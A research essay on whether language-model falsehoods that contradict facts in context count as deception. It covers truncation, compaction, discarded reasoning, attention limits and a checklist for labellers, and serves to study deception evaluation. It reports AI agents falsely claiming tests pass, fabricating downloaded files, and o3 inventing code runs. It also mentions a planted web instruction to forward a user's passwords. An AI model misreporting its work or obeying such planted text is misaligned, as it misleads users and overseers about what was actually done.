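# True Information in Context as a Criterion for Language-Model Deception

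## The criterion and the argument behind it

Language models often make false statements, and people who study AI deception need a way to tell deceptive ones from honest mistakes. A common rule counts a statement as deceptive if it contradicts a correct fact in the model's input, whether that fact was in the prompt, an earlier turn of the conversation or a tool result. We can call this rule the *availability criterion*, since it depends on whether the fact was available to the model when it wrote.

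Take a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands for a user. It runs a project's test suite, and the log records 3 failures among 41 tests. The agent then reports that all 41 pass. By the availability criterion this is deception. But several quite different histories could have produced the sentence:

- Some piece of software cut the log before it reached the model, and the lines with the failures never arrived.
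- The lines arrived, and the model missed them.
- The model registered the failures, but an expectation from training (tests usually pass after a fix) decided the wording.
- The model wrote what a finished task calls for, without regard to whether it was true.
- The model registered the failures and reported otherwise so that the user would not learn of them.

Only the last of these is concealment, and the report alone cannot show which one occurred.

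Mismatches between reports and records are common in practice. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real sessions between developers and agents, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37%). They call such claims "unfaithful", which implies nothing about motive, and some of their cases show why a neutral word is wise. One agent ran a code checker called Biome through a filter that kept only the summary line, then announced "All clean". Later validation found a formatting error. The agent's own filter would have hidden any complaint Biome printed. Another agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported 14 pending. The wrong count had no obvious benefit to anyone. Yet the agent's own records had the right numbers, so a rule based only on the records has no obvious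 way to distinguish this case from a hidden test failure.

### What reaches a model, and what comes out

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that holds whatever the model retains from its training text. The context is all the text and images that the model receives as input when it produces an output, including instructions, earlier turns and tool results. The weights normally stay fixed from one conversation to the next, while the context changes. A model can give the capital of France from its weights, but the fact that three tests failed can come only from its context.

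For each token it processes, the network computes how heavily to draw on each earlier token, a weighting called attention. An important line in the context can receive little attention and have almost no effect on the output. The term *uptake* therefore refers to the model processing a fact in a way that allows the fact to influence what it does or says.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how a model produces each token. The tokens so far determine the model's state, the state determines a score for every possible next token, and a selection rule picks one. The rule may take the top-scoring token, or it may sample, which means drawing at random with better odds for higher scores. Under sampling, a model whose scores favour "3 failed" will occasionally print "all passed". One unlucky token can be enough, because the model continues from its own words.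 Shkolnikov calls it selection misattribution to read such an output as the model's preference. Sampling therefore adds a sixth history to the five above.

An agent is a model running in a loop. At each step the model requests an action, such as running the tests, which other software carries out, and the result comes back as text in the model's context. With GPT-6, according to OpenAI's developer documentation, the customer's application runs the tool and returns the result. Code outside the model therefore determines how much of a test log the model receives. When a long session outgrows the model's input limit, the software often replaces earlier parts of the context with a summary, a step called compaction. OpenAI acknowledged when presenting its GPT-6 Astra model that each compaction can leave out details about why a fix failed. Its coding tool Codex now keeps earlier test results and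 tool outputs searchable, even where the model's notes omit them.

An evaluator usually works from a transcript, the human-readable record of the session, which can differ from the model's context. An evaluator who finds three failures in the full log still has to find out whether the model's context included them.

### Error, hallucination, lie, deception, omission

An error is a false statement that comes from a mistake. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) uses "hallucination" more broadly, for output that is incorrect, nonsensical or unfaithful to the information in the model's context, and reserves "lie" for a wrong answer from a speaker that knows the right one. Under those definitions, the report of 41 passing tests is a hallucination because it contradicts the context. It is also a lie only if the model knew about the failures.

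Similar fabrications can be labelled hallucination in one source and deception in another. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes factual hallucinations, which concern the world, from situational ones, which concern the model's own circumstances. In tests for its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, prompts asked the model to run code or read a file when it had no tool for doing so. The model avoided inventing a result 87% of the time, and Anthropic scored the remainder as hallucination. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes agents that could not download a file, made up its contents and carried on as if the download had worked, and it calls this deception. These agents had run into the failure before they wrote their reports, so a contrary fact was available to them. The availability criterion seems to explain the different labels, though neither source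 uses that name.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 likewise lists hallucinating inputs and falsely claiming to have finished a task as separate faults, both less frequent than in previous models. An agent that hallucinates a passing log would show the first fault and one that ignores a failing log would show the second, although both might give the user the same report.

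Deception in the strict sense also requires a purpose. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines it for language models as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate information to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone else to accomplish some outcome. They distinguish it from being wrong, from hallucinating, and from saying known falsehoods without meaning to deceive, as an actor does on stage. A speaker can also deceive without lying, by using only true statements to mislead.

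Some researchers drop the requirement of a purpose altogether. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts as deception any misrepresentation that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. It leaves out intent because the field has not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to these systems. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) has a category of behavioural deception that requires no goal and includes ordinary false claims about the world. In that vocabulary, the test report is deceptive whichever history produced it, and calling it deceptive is not an accusation. The availability criterion matters most when someone wants the stricter meaning.

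Omission needs its own treatment because an agent that writes "I fixed the parser and ran the test suite" without mentioning that three tests failed has stated nothing false. Under the labelling rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026), an omission is deceptive only if there is evidence that the model was trying to create or maintain a seriously wrong picture for the reader, so a merely shortened answer does not qualify. *LH-Deception* (2025), which simulates long working relationships between a model and its supervisor, has a judge look for "concealment", meaning strategic omission or understatement of known, material information. The judge must infer what the model knew from the round in question and the full history of the interaction.

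### Four premises

Spelled out, the reasoning from an available fact to a verdict of deception runs as follows.

1. The fact was in the model's context.
2. The model's report contradicted the fact.
3. A model that has a fact in its context knows that fact.
4. A speaker who knows a fact and reports the contrary is trying to mislead.

It follows that the model was trying to mislead. The argument is valid, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt a premise. Premises 1 and 2 are about the particular case, and an evaluator can check them against records. Premises 3 and 4 are generalisations about models and speakers that evaluators often rely on without stating.

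The discussion starts with premise 1 and the question of when a fact counts as available. Testing this premise requires reconstructing the model's exact input, and comparing that input with the wording of the model's report settles premise 2. Premise 3 takes longer to assess. The discussion covers evidence on how models miss facts, then evidence on how prior expectations override the context, and then philosophical accounts of belief and lying, which bear on whether a model "knows" what its context contains. Premise 4 comes last, with the experiments that label models' reports by the facts in context and the tests that try to separate concealment from failed retrieval.

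Even the checkable premises can be false. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in agents, includes a case similar to the test-log example. The agent announced "All tests passing", called the task complete and declared the system ready for release. The evaluation classified this as behavioural deception and ruled out ordinary error and tool failure. It cited two pieces of evidence: the faulty file had not changed, which the agent's own history would show, and a hidden validation test run by the evaluators had failed. The visible tests checked only that the code could be imported and that it handled empty dictionaries, so they did not cover the defect. Premise 1 therefore looks sound for "task complete" but doubtful for "all tests passing", because the agent could not see the test that failed.

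Premise 2 also has borderline cases. Yang and colleagues distinguish claims that contradict the records from claims that go further than the records support, and they note that a lack of support does not make a claim false. Reporting "all clean" after a filtered check is an unsupported claim, and counting it as a contradiction makes premise 2 too easy to satisfy.

The best case for premise 3 is an argument from competence. Anthropic concedes that there is "no bright line" between a model that ignores mistakes and one that misses them, but says that ignoring becomes the more likely explanation as models get better at spotting errors. It therefore treats failures of diligence as potential alignment failures, meaning failures of the model's aims and not just its skill. One of its tests resembles the opening example. Anthropic fills a model's context with the record of a coding session that contains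 clear signs of failure, such as failing tests, and asks for a summary of the work. Earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did much better than most of its predecessors, though slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8.

The argument from competence has some force, because a model that can find an obscure bug in a large code base probably does not overlook the word "FAILED" in a short log. This makes oversight a less likely explanation across many cases but cannot rule it out in any one of them. Anthropic describes these tests as relatively short and less predictive of the long sessions where such failures are most likely. Anthropic also picked sessions in which the original model had misled the user, which makes the test harder and its raw rates a poor guide to everyday use. The "dishonesty rate" counts summaries that did not volunteer the failures, so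 it includes omissions as well as false reports.

Shkolnikov challenges premise 4 with the example of a machine that flips two coins. One coin decides whether the machine will trade on insider information, and the other decides whether it will admit this to the user. (The set-up echoes a well-known experiment with a simulated stock trader.) With fair coins, a quarter of the runs give "will trade, will not admit", and an evaluator who judges by outcomes would call those runs deceitful, but nothing in the machine selects the false statement for its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov suggests comparing falsehoods that bring an advantage with falsehoods that bring none, by checking whether the system denies trades it made more readily than it confesses to trades it never made. The equivalent check for the coding agent is whether it ever reports failures when every test has passed.

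The coin machine knows nothing, so strictly speaking it counts against judging by outcomes, not against premise 4 as applied to speakers that do have knowledge. Role-play is a more direct problem for that premise. Smith and colleagues discuss a prompt from MASK, a benchmark that measures whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who has a breach to hide and is asked about it by the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that all was well and included stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK would mark the reply dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. The model appears to have understood that fact, but it also appears to have been writing fiction, in which case it was not trying to deceive anyone.

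Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) accept premise 3 without going on to premise 4. In *Telling FIBS*, they build detectors for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false, and say explicitly that they do not aim to detect deceptive intent. This position is more careful, but it still needs premise 3, which they make true by definition. They count a model as believing a statement if its context contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool result that states it.

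### Why evaluators adopted the criterion

The criterion is attractive because it is hard to establish which facts a model knows from training. Suppose a model gives the wrong date for a battle. It may never have learned the date, it may have learned it and failed to recall it, or it may be lying. Nobody can check by looking the date up in the weights. Researchers usually get around this by asking more than once. MASK draws out the model's belief and then applies pressure. An Anthropic test asks directly whether an invented thing exists and separately asks how people usually apply it. If a model rejects the thing when asked directly but plays along with the indirect question, Anthropic interprets this as accepting something the model knows to be false. That may be right, but it assumes that the model could recall what it knew equally well under both wordings. Smith and colleagues add that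 a model that is keeping up a lie may also keep it up under questioning.

Another approach fixes the motive instead of the knowledge. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) puts an intent to lie into the model's instructions, directly or by casting it as, say, a salesperson who must sell at any cost. For simple factual questions it then defines

P(hallucination) = 1 − P(truth)

P(lying) = 1 − P(truth | lying intent)

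where the probabilities are those of a true answer without and with the lying intent. The experimenter knows the motive, having supplied it. But the lying rate counts every false answer given under such instructions, including those the model would have got wrong anyway, and it cannot help with an agent that misreports its tests when no one has told it to.

A planted fact avoids much of this trouble. The experimenter writes the log, or keeps a copy of it, and so knows what the model was given without having to ask it. Hollinsworth and colleagues call a falsehood contextual when the evidence against it is in the context, and introspective when the label depends on further knowledge about the model. For example, the same denial of a hidden goal may be a lie from one model and the truth from another. Contextual labels depend on the transcript alone, so the same data can be used for any model.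 They assembled 163,016 labelled transcripts, about three quarters of them made by adding follow-up questions such as "Did you answer accurately?" to existing datasets. They write that no one has to question a model to verify its beliefs so long as the model is "competent", an assumption on which premise 3 depends entirely.

The reported share of wrong labels is 0.74%, judged by another model, Claude Fable 5, using a similar definition of contextual falsehood. This figure shows how consistently the labels follow the rule, but it doesn't help determine whether the rule identifies beliefs.

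Scoring can also take little work. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) covers 14 combinations of coding agents and models, with each scenario run three times. It compares what an agent changed on disk with what the agent said, using only counts and fixed lists of phrases. One count flags runs in which the agent claims the tests pass but the command log shows that it never ran them. No human or model has to judge intent, which is an advantage when new models appear every few weeks.

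There is also some evidence that labels of this kind track more than contradictions in the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues used their contextual falsehoods to train probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, and then tested the probes on introspective cases. In one comparison, two models trained to have different hidden goals both denied having the same goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. The transcripts had the same structure, yet the best probe scored 99.5% at telling them apart, where guessing would score 50%. That result would be hard to explain if the contextual labels captured only contradictions in the text. It is only indirect evidence about the coding agent, though, because the probed model had not written nearly any of the training examples, so the probes learned mostly from its internal response to falsehoods attributed to it. It is still unclear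 whether an agent that writes its own false report at the end of a long session has registered the failing lines at all.

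## When a fact counts as available to the model

Asking whether an agent registered the failing lines makes sense only if those lines were in its input. Premise 1 can be harder to check than it looks. An input is only text and images, and somebody could have saved a copy, but a long session consists of many *calls*, each a single request to the model with its own context, and the software that runs the agent may add, cut or replace material between calls. The relevant context is that of the call that produced the report.

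Presence in that context is necessary but not enough. An agent that disregards an outdated log, or a sentence on a suspicious web page, is behaving sensibly. A workable definition is that a fact is available for a report when it meets five conditions:

- The software delivered the fact in the same call that produced the report.
- The fact was legible in the form in which it arrived.
- The context stated the fact, or the fact followed from the context in a few steps.
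- Nothing later in the context superseded it.
- It came from a source that the model had reason to trust.

Evaluators can settle delivery from logs, if the right logs exist. The other conditions take judgement.

### Delivery in the same call

OpenAI treats each request as independent, so a model has nothing from an earlier turn unless the application resends it or has OpenAI's servers attach it. Developers can give a model background in a developer message or in top-level instructions, which look much alike in a transcript. A developer message at the start of a conversation stays in the history of the requests chained to it, while top-level instructions apply only to the request that carries them. Suppose a developer writes "the payment tests are switched off this week" in the top-level instructions of the first request and does not repeat it in the second. In the second request, the user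 asks whether anything tests the payment code, and the agent says yes. The developer's sentence was not in the model's context when it answered, though a transcript with the instructions printed at the top would make the answer look like a contradiction.

Evaluators can also misjudge when a fact reached the model. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes asynchronous tool calls, which let the model keep reasoning, or answer other parts of a request, while a tool is running. When the result is ready, the application returns it under the identifier of the original call. A viewer that groups each result with its call would display the test log above a report that the model wrote before receiving the log.

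Coding tools often truncate command output, which can run to thousands of lines. OpenAI's Codex, for example, has included a function for this, which appears in the code change *Fix is_api_message to correctly exclude reasoning messages (#6156)*. A function that kept only the beginning and end of a log would lose the error messages in the middle but might keep a last line reading "3 failed, 38 passed". Knowing that a log was truncated therefore doesn't settle premise 1, and an evaluator has to check which lines remained. If the model receives a notice of the cut, the fact that it has seen only part of the log is also available to it.

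### What agents keep between turns

A turn is a user's message and everything the model does in response. In long sessions, later calls omit much of the material from earlier turns.

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes an optional feature that clears old tool results. By default, once the prompt passes 100,000 tokens, the API (the interface through which an application sends its requests) keeps the three most recent tool uses and replaces the results of older ones with placeholder text. The calls themselves stay visible, so an agent that ran the test suite and then opened four files could see that it had run the tests and that a result had once existed, but not what the result was. The edit happens on Anthropic's servers, and the application keeps the full history. This is a problem for an evaluator, because the copy that is easiest to get still contains the test result. Each response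 lists how many tool results the API cleared, so anyone who saved the responses can find the discrepancy.

Anthropic clears older tool results on the rationale that the model no longer needs them once it has processed them. That may be true for completing the task, but it holds for the final report only if the model noticed what mattered the first time and included it in its later messages. Developers can exempt particular tools from clearing, or give the model a memory tool for saving facts to a file before the results are cleared.

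Compaction goes further by replacing earlier messages with a summary. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, Claude writes the summary itself, though developers can keep recent turns word for word. The overview recommends a custom summarisation prompt when the default summary omits something a later turn needs. In the version described in Anthropic's *Compaction*, the API drops every message before the summary. *Context editing* gives an example in which a session shrinks from nearly 100,000 tokens to two or three thousand. It also lists tasks that need precise recall of early details among those less suited to compaction.

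The page also lets developers assign the summary to a faster or cheaper model. Suppose the cheaper model reads a log with three failures and writes "tests pass" in the summary. The main model then repeats the false statement, which is in its context, while the log no longer is. A labeller with the full history would probably blame the main model for the summarising model's mistake.

Claude's summary is readable, but OpenAI returns an encrypted item that carries forward the important state and reasoning, and describes it as opaque and not meant for people to interpret. A passage of OpenAI's documentation, quoted by a user in the forum thread *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, says that user messages stay verbatim, while earlier assistant messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning go into the encrypted item. On that account, if the user mentions three failures, that message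 is kept in full, but if only the tool reported them, nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the encrypted item includes them. Premise 1 should then be labeled "unknown", unless a later message repeats the fact. The same problem can arise in evaluations, because Inspect, the evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can hand compaction over to the model's provider.

A model's earlier reasoning can also be missing from its context. A reasoning model writes working notes before it answers, and users see at most a summary of them. By default, OpenAI omits notes from earlier turns for models released before GPT-5.6 and includes them for GPT-5.6 models. A field in each response records which setting applied. Even when the setting includes them, the API removes the notes in certain cases, such as when the application switches to another model family or, from GPT-6.2 on,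 when someone edits an earlier tool result.

Earlier reasoning can be unavailable to the model on one turn of a conversation and available again on the next. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1. If an application sends one turn to Fable, the next to Opus and a third to Fable, the reasoning from the first turn is missing on the second and available again on the third. The API raises no error, and the saved messages do not change. Some applications use a router that picks the model automatically, so the developer may not have chosen the switch.

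When earlier reasoning is dropped from the context, the model loses anything it worked out or decided there and didn't write elsewhere, such as that it had estimated a figure because it could not measure it. An evaluator who reads "I'll estimate this" in the first turn's reasoning therefore cannot assume that the model still had that sentence when it called the figure "measured" in the second turn. Losing the reasoning does not by itself remove a test log, since tool results are separate items.

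### Legibility, inference, later information and trust

A fact can arrive in a form that the model cannot read. Suppose a user pastes a screenshot of test results with the failures in small red type. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.5 preserves more visual detail in images by default. With less detail, the same screenshot might reach a model with the failures reduced to red smudges. The labeller should therefore view the image at the resolution the model received, not in the original file. A legible line that the model overlooks still counts as available, and how the model came to overlook it is a question about uptake.

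Facts that follow from the context are harder to classify. Suppose a test log contains only "41 collected, 38 passed". The fact that not all 41 tests passed is available, but the fact that three failed is not, because those three may have been skipped. The number of inference steps has to be limited, because otherwise a prompt that stated the axioms of arithmetic would make an enormous number of unproved theorems available. There is no natural cutoff, but a practical approach is to write out the derivation and note which line of the context each step uses. If the derivation takes more than two or three steps, or needs specialist knowledge from outside the context, the labeller should check whether the model can draw the inference when asked directly.

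Later events can make information in the context out of date. An agent that sees three failures, repairs the code, runs the tests again and sees 41 passes can truthfully report that all tests pass, even though its context still contains "3 failed". It is easier to miss the case where an agent sees 41 passes, edits one more file and reports that all tests pass without running them again. Nothing in its context contradicts the report, but its evidence predates the last edit. User corrections raise the same problem. GPT-6 accepts new instructions while it is working, and OpenAI's system preserves the completed work and includes the update in a continuation. A paragraph written before the correction may therefore still contain the old figure, in which case the labeller has to determine whether the model had a chance to revise it before delivering the report.

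Evaluators seem most likely to skip the trust condition, because they know which statement is true and the model does not. Suppose a web page correctly announces the withdrawal of a software release but also tells any AI reading it to forward the user's passwords. A model would have good reason to discount the whole page and rely on the official release notes, but if those notes are a day behind, its answer will be false. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes teaching models to ignore malicious instructions in web content as one defence against such attacks. Anthropic likewise tells developers that files the user would not expect Claude to trust should appear only in tool results.

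Tool results can still be good evidence. Test logs arrive in tool results, and nothing in the context is better evidence of whether the tests passed. The rules about channels mostly concern whose *instructions* a model should follow. When deciding whether to believe a statement, the model should consider where it came from and how well that source could know whether it was true.

### A model without a record of its own actions

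In April 2025 the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*, about an early version of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model. This version had no tool for running code, yet it repeatedly claimed to have run code. In one conversation it claimed to have done so on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and to have copied the numbers into its answer. In another, a user asked for a large random prime number, and the model gave one that it claimed to have tested. The number was not prime, and when questioned, the model attributed the mistake to a copying error. OpenAI later acknowledged in the *GPT-5 System Card* that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions and fabricated prior experiences.

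One of Transluce's hypotheses involves discarded reasoning. When the user asks in a second turn how the model found the number, the reasoning that produced it is no longer in the context. The model has only the user's messages and its own earlier answer, so it cannot check whether it guessed. It can then easily write a plausible story that fits the earlier answer, particularly if that answer already mentioned running code.

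OpenAI's current documentation supports the first half of this, since every model released before GPT-5.6 discards earlier reasoning by default. But the missing reasoning may not explain the fabrications. It cannot explain a false claim made in the same turn as the supposed action, because the reasoning for that turn is still in the context. Transluce also suggested that training methods which reward correct final answers could encourage the behaviour. A researcher could test the effect of missing reasoning fairly directly with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which can run with earlier reasoning included or left out. The test would hold the first turn fixed and ask the same follow-up question under both settings. If missing reasoning is the main cause, including it should greatly reduce the made-up explanations.

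If the hypothesis about the follow-up answers is right, the fact that the model had guessed was not in its context, so contradicting that fact does not count against the model under the availability criterion. The missing reasoning also excuses the model for not knowing how it got the number. But the answer is still seriously wrong, because "I ran this on a laptop" claims knowledge of a particular event, and the model had no basis for that claim. A human witness who cannot remember an evening but gives a detailed account of it is similarly at fault, even if the witness is not hiding anything. The model could have accurately said that it had no record of how it got the number and no tool for running code.

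The appropriate label is "unsupported claim", or "fabrication" if the labeller wants a stronger word. A possible exception is when the context listed the model's tools and none of them could run code. It would then follow in one step that the model could not run code, so "I ran the code" would contradict an available fact in both the first turn and the second.

### Absence as information

That exception relies on something missing from the context, and OpenAI has measured how models respond to a simpler case of missing information. For the *GPT-5 System Card*, it removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. The model should point out that the chart is missing, and OpenAI reports the share of responses classified as deceptive. It also ran three related tests on the same pair of models. In the coding test, the agent faces an obstacle it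 cannot remove, such as missing network access. The browsing test uses broken tools. The third test, AbstentionBench, consists largely of questions that have no good answer, and the score is the share of those questions on which the model properly declines.

| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, deception rate | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| Broken browsing tools, deception rate | 0.61 | 0.11 |
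| Coding with an obstacle, deception rate | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| AbstentionBench, recall (higher is better) | 0.44 | 0.53 |

Nothing in the context states that the image is missing, but the question presupposes a chart and a look at the rest of the input shows there is none, so this fact easily meets the condition about few steps. Whether o3 took that step is harder to determine. It may have registered that the chart was missing and bluffed, or it may have gone straight from a familiar type of question to a familiar type of answer. OpenAI's wording is consistent with both explanations. The card scores these responses as deception, yet it describes earlier models in the same situation as having hallucinated answers.

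OpenAI simulated broken tools in training by disabling them or making them return error codes, which explicitly indicate that something went wrong. For o3, the rate was higher when nothing indicated that something was missing (0.87) than when the tools were broken (0.61). One would expect that pattern if the model often failed to notice what was missing, but this is weak evidence because the two tests differ in many other ways.

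The fall from 0.87 to 0.09 is also hard to interpret as a change in honesty. In training, OpenAI had removed important content from users' requests and rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it could not do the task, which is nearly the same as the missing-image test. The model may have become more willing to say that content is missing when it notices, or it may have learned to check for missing content. Its score on AbstentionBench, which covers a wider range of questions, improved by only nine percentage points. This is more consistent with the model having learned to handle particular situations than with it having learned a general lesson.

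None of these figures describes ordinary use. OpenAI used an automated monitor to read the reasoning behind a large sample of representative conversations, and it flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On a separate set of labelled conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. In March 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking on representative prompts for the kinds of deception in the GPT-5 card and two more from its earlier research, one of which is using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

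Information also goes missing from the context in real sessions, and the documentation on context editing suggests which cases are fair to hold against a model. A cleared tool result leaves a placeholder, so a model that reports the contents of a cleared log as if it could still read them has contradicted a notice in its context. Discarded reasoning may leave no trace, so a model that fails to mention its missing reasoning may have had no way to know that there had been any.

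### What counts as contradicting the fact

Under the strictest rule for premise 2, which is also the easiest to apply, a report contradicts a fact if the two cannot both be true. For example, "All 41 tests pass" contradicts "3 failed" if both describe the same run. This rule excludes unsupported claims, which Yang and colleagues also keep separate, but it also excludes much of what people ordinarily object to.

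In the missing-image test, a model that answers "the blue curve peaks at 40" may be correct, since the removed chart exists and the model might guess well. The answer implies that the model looked at the chart, which conflicts with the fact that it received no image, though the sentence itself does not contradict that fact. Nearly everyone would read the answer that way, so OpenAI's decision to count it as deception is reasonable, but it is a broader rule than the strict one. A format that accepts only a bare number would make the implication weaker, because the model could not say that the chart was missing.

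Work reports often imply things they don't state. "All the tests I ran pass" implies that the agent ran most of the tests, which is misleading if it ran only 5 of 41. Labellers should record such cases as misleading implications or omissions, separately from false reports, because readers disagree much more about what a sentence implies than about what it states. It helps if labellers write out the implied claim in full. If two labellers write different claims, the implication is too uncertain to support a label.

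"Done" is ambiguous. It may mean that the agent has edited the code, that it has also tested it, or that the result is ready for customers. OpenAI's advice for long tasks is to define what counts as done and how the model should verify its work. If the prompt includes such a definition, a labeller can compare the agent's claim with the log. Otherwise, the labeller should take the weakest meaning that a reasonable user would accept. An agent that says "done" after making the requested change but not running the tests probably does not contradict its own history, whereas one that has changed no files does so under any meaning of the word.

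The labeller also needs to know which message was the final report. Agents write interim updates, and OpenAI warns that an application may mistake an update for the final answer if it loses the marker that separates the two. An update such as "The tests look fine so far" may be accurate halfway through the run but false as a verdict on the finished work.

When a user asks for fiction, a false sentence in it is not a report, because the model is not telling the user that the events happened. The secret service prompt from MASK is a case of this or close to it. A job title alone does not create fiction. An agent told "you are a senior engineer" is still reporting to a real user about real tests. Similarly, if an agent translates a project's README into German and the README falsely states that all tests pass, the agent is not making that claim itself. But if the user asks whether the tests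 pass and the agent, having seen them fail, replies only that they do according to the README, it quotes the README accurately but misleadingly implies that the tests pass.

A model that leaves out a required citation breaks an instruction, which may be a fault, but it doesn't contradict anything. OpenAI's monitor flagged gpt-5-thinking more often than o3 only in this category, where the model decides not to cite sources despite instructions to do so. In many of those cases, there were no relevant sources to cite.

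### A checklist for labellers

1. Find the message that served as the final report and the call that produced it.
2. Get the input to that call as the model received it. If only the application's history survives, check the saved responses for cleared tool results, compaction and dropped reasoning.
3. Copy out the words or the part of the image that state the fact. If they could survive only inside an encrypted summary, write "unknown" and stop.
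4. If nothing states the fact, write out the steps that lead to it.
5. Read everything in the context after the fact, looking for corrections, new test runs and edits.
6. Write down where the fact came from and any reason the model had to doubt it.
7. Put the fact and the report side by side. If both could be true, use "unsupported claim", "misleading implication" or "omission" in place of "contradiction".
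8. Check that the sentence is the model's own statement to the user, and not part of a story or a quotation.
9. Leave the model's motive blank.

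## How models miss facts in their context

A labeller using the checklist may find that a model's report contradicts a fact in its context, but have no evidence of how the model processed that fact. Premise 3 assumes that a model knows whatever its context contains. The simplest way this assumption can be false is a *retrieval failure*, in which the model fails to use an available fact when it needs it. In the opening example, the failing lines would have been in the coding agent's context but had no effect on what it wrote.

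Retrieval failures were common in the models of 2023 but are now rare on simple tests. Whether a retrieval failure plausibly explains a false report depends on the model and its context.

### How attention divides among tokens

A language model contains many copies of the attention mechanism, called heads, arranged in layers. For each token the model processes, a head gives every earlier token a score for how well it matches. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

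weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_N))

Here s_j is the score of token j, and N is the number of tokens the head can attend to. The weights add up to 1, so a larger weight on one token leaves less for the others.

Suppose that one token in a test log records a failure and scores 8 points higher than n other tokens, which all have the same score. Its weight is then e^8 / (e^8 + n). Since e^8 is about 2,981, the relevant token gets a weight of about 0.75 when n is 1,000, 0.23 when n is 10,000, and 0.03 when n is 100,000. In the longest case, 97% of the head's weight is on irrelevant tokens, even though the relevant token matches as well as before. Its lead would have to grow from 8 points to about 12.6 to bring its weight back to 0.75.

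The same formula shows how much a lookalike token can reduce the weight on the relevant one. Suppose the context also contains a log from an earlier run, and one of its tokens scores as high as the relevant token. With 1,000 ordinary tokens, the weight on the relevant token falls from 0.75 to 0.43, the same drop that 2,981 extra ordinary tokens would cause.

Real models do much better than this calculation suggests, for several reasons:

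- A large model has hundreds or thousands of heads that score tokens in different ways, and it may be enough for one of them to pick out the right line.
- Training can produce leads of more than 8 points, and most of the text in a long session scores far lower than a serious competitor would.
- Early layers can copy information about the failure into the model's representations of later tokens, which gives later layers several places to find it.
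- The model repeats the whole process for every token it writes. A reasoning model can also quote the line in its notes, which puts a fresh copy near the end of the context.

The calculation therefore explains how length can hurt, but can't predict how much it will hurt a particular model.

### Heads that copy from the context

Only a small share of heads seem to do most of the work of fetching facts. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified these heads with the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the experimenter hides a sentence (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and asks a question that only the needle answers. They counted a head as copying a token when the token with the head's largest weight was in the needle and was also the token the model wrote next. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that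 it copies:

retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

where k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set of tokens the head copied. They averaged this over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and the needle at ten different depths. Only 3% to 6% of heads had an average score above 0.1, the threshold for calling something a retrieval head. Between 45% and 73% never copied anything.

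Wu and colleagues then disabled heads. One needle stated that the best way to spend time in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in sunny weather. With some of the retrieval heads disabled, the model's answer included the sandwich but not the park. With all of them disabled, it recommended visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Disabling the same number of random heads did much less damage. Once about 50 retrieval heads were disabled, roughly 5% of the total, every model tested scored below 50 on the needle test.

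This experiment matters for premise 3 because it deliberately causes a retrieval failure. The context and the question stay the same, and nothing gives the model a reason to mislead anyone about San Francisco, yet it writes a fluent, confident sentence that contradicts a fact in the context. An evaluator applying the availability criterion would call that answer deceptive.

The models made similar errors with no heads disabled. In some cases the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong passage, as might happen if an agent copied "41 passed" from an older log. In others the model invented an answer while its retrieval heads put most of their attention on the first token of the input, which carries little information. Disabling retrieval heads did little harm when a model answered exam questions directly, but it significantly hurt answers that the model wrote out step by step,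 because each step has to refer back to the question and to earlier steps.

These were fairly small models from 2023 and 2024, and an experiment that disables heads can't measure how often the heads fail on their own. The definition also covers only word-for-word copying, and *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still uses essentially the same copying test. An agent that paraphrases "3 failed" as "a few tests are still broken" may rely partly on other heads.

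### Position in the context

The best-known early evidence on missed facts concerns where in the context a fact appears. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each question came with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, exactly one of which contained the answer. The others were the closest matches a search system could find that didn't contain the answer, so they were often on the same topic. Accuracy followed a U-shaped curve, highest when the passage with the answer came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle.

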